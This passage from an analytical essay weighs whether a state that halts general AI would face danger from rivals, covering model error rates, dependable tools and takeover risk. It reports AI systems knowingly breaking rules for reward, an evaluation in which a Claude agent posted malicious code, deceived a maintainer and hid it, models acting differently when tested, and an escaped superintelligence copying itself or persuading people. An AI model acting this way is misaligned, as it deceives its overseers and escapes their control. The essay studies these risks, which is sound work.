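| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

These rates don't show how much each model knows. Out of 100 questions, a model that knew 80 answers and guessed wrong on 59 per cent of the rest would give about 12 wrong answers, while one that knew 60 and guessed wrong on 4 per cent of the rest would give one or two. The less knowledgeable model could therefore be safer to rely on.

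Rule-breaking is more worrying than guessing. Rendall and colleagues cite 2026 incident reports from METR, OpenAI and AISI as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to earn a reward. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes an AISI safety evaluation in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public site to complete its task, then deceived the person who maintained the software and tried to hide what it had done. Leading models can also often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result, so good test results are weaker evidence of obedience than they seem.

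Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he and Geoffrey Hinton warned that this method rewards AI for getting a high score rather than for helping people, Field reports. As AI becomes more capable, it learns to game the grading. A developer who relied on those scores could easily mistake an AI that was good at passing tests for one that was under control.

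A rival could still gain power with such agents. US forces used Claude in a military campaign, and Anthropic's models seem to have sped up the company's research, although the AI wasn't perfectly reliable in either case. An agent that fails or cheats on one job in twenty is still valuable if people or programs can easily check its work. The claim that AI absorbs power therefore doesn't apply to agents like today's, and a halting state would have to deal with whatever the rival gained from them.

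### Could dependable tools be an advantage?

Aguirre says in *Keep the Future Human* that current AI is not trustworthy enough for weapons and command systems. He wants any system that acts on its own to come with a number for how likely it is to fail and a reason to believe that number. Tegmark compares this to the rule that jet engines must fail less than once in a million hours.

Suppose an agent does a job worth 10 units and succeeds 99 per cent of the time, while a tool does a job worth only 1 unit but succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time. If each failure costs c units, the average gains are

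agent: 9.9 − 0.01c

tool: 0.9999 − 0.0001c

The tool is the better choice when a failure would do more than about 900 units of damage. Most programming mistakes do far less damage than that, but shooting down an airliner would do far more.

A halting state could try to become the supplier that hospitals, banks and allied armies trust most. Its engineers could study the same pre-halt models for ten years, learn their weaknesses and build checks around them, while the rival's engineers would have to restart testing with each new model. However, the old models would keep many of their faults. For example, a state that halted with GPT-6.2 Astra would be left with a model that often guesses, although it could have the model look up facts in a reliable database.

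The rival could also build dependable tools and use its agents only where mistakes would do little harm. Dependability would therefore give the halting state a lasting advantage mainly if the rival was careless. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre expects competition to encourage such carelessness. A commander whose AI keeps giving good advice will question it less, and may eventually do little more than approve its decisions. If that happened across the rival's armed forces, a single hidden fault could do enormous damage in a war. But the halting state could not count on the rival being careless, because some armies and companies would be more careful.

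### Powerful agents that still obey

A halting state would be in the most danger of coercion if its rival's developers kept control of an AI strong enough to transform the rival's economy and armed forces. Aguirre argues that uncontrolled AGI would threaten everyone, while controlled AGI would threaten any adversary that developed it more slowly. That threat would extend to a halting state, which would not be developing AGI at all.

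Nobody knows how long the rival could keep control of general AI. Aguirre expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to be quick. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano estimates about a one in three chance that superintelligence arrives within a year if developers do not slow down. He also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control it, though he hopes AI will help find a solution.

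If the rival kept control for only six months, it would have little time to build new weapons or enlarge its economy, but it could still break into foreign networks, improve the software in its existing weapons, and threaten to do more. If it kept control for 20 years, it could reach the full economic gap in Sytsma's simulations, which assume that agents reliably obey. A rival that stopped improving its AI before losing control of it would therefore be a more dangerous military opponent than one that rushed ahead and lost control.

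### Would a rival take the risk?

Tegmark expects the United States and China each to avoid uncontrollable AGI out of self-interest once their leaders understand the danger. He expects both to keep building more powerful AI that they can control, and he thinks neither would have a reason to try to conquer the other, given existing nuclear deterrence. A state that halted general AI would then face a rival with excellent tools instead of a superintelligence. But his definition of tools is broad, and it might include powerful general agents that a stricter halt would forbid.

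Leaders who understood the danger might also decide to accept it. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. The government considers the two outcomes equally bad. If it cared only about national survival, it would build the superintelligence because that is the smaller risk.

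A halt that everyone could verify might change that decision. If the chance that anyone else would build superintelligence fell from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, building it would be five times as dangerous as waiting. This would persuade a rival that acted out of fear, but might not persuade one that wanted to dominate other countries or estimated its own risk of losing control at 1 per cent.

The number of possible rivals makes this harder. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most had no realistic chance of leading the field, but the least cautious of the capable developers could decide the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet racing to build superintelligence.

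A rival might also lose control by mistake. Christiano tells Patel that developers' ways of assessing risk are probably not good enough to show when things are starting to go wrong. He adds that theft could make it harder to slow down, because a thief might release a stolen copy of a company's AI while the company paused to make it safer. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano wants AI companies to stop work on better algorithms now.

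### AI that nobody controls

*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and even the US president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. Christiano thinks the risk of this within three years is high, and puts the risk for the next year at around 10 per cent. These are one expert's judgements, and researchers disagree widely about them.

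If the rival lost control of its AI, it would have gained nothing by refusing to halt, but the halting states would not be safe. In Gans's condition, R includes the resources of everyone weaker than the AI's owner, so an AI that took everything from the rival would also take everything from the rival's weaker neighbours. Rendall and colleagues suggest that an escaped superintelligence could spread copies of itself over the internet or persuade people to help it. Even without being hostile, it could harm people by using resources they needed. A coalition with most of the world's AI chips might be an early target, since the AI would need chips to run on. Nuclear deterrence would offer little protection, because the AI would have no cities or population to lose.

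*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* is more hopeful. It draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that even AGI with the wrong goals would probably cooperate with people or avoid them, and would be quite unlikely to subjugate or eradicate them. This reasoning is about groups that have some power over each other, so it might not apply to a state with much older AI, which might have too little to offer or threaten.

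Rendall and colleagues think people could stop a general AI they could not reliably control only before it became superintelligent. A halting state would therefore have good reason to watch its rival's data centres, even if it expected the rival's project to end in disaster. They also recommend that countries work together on AI safety research, so that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to control it. This would be a difficult choice for a halting state, because the research that made a catastrophe less likely could also give its rival powerful AI that obeyed.
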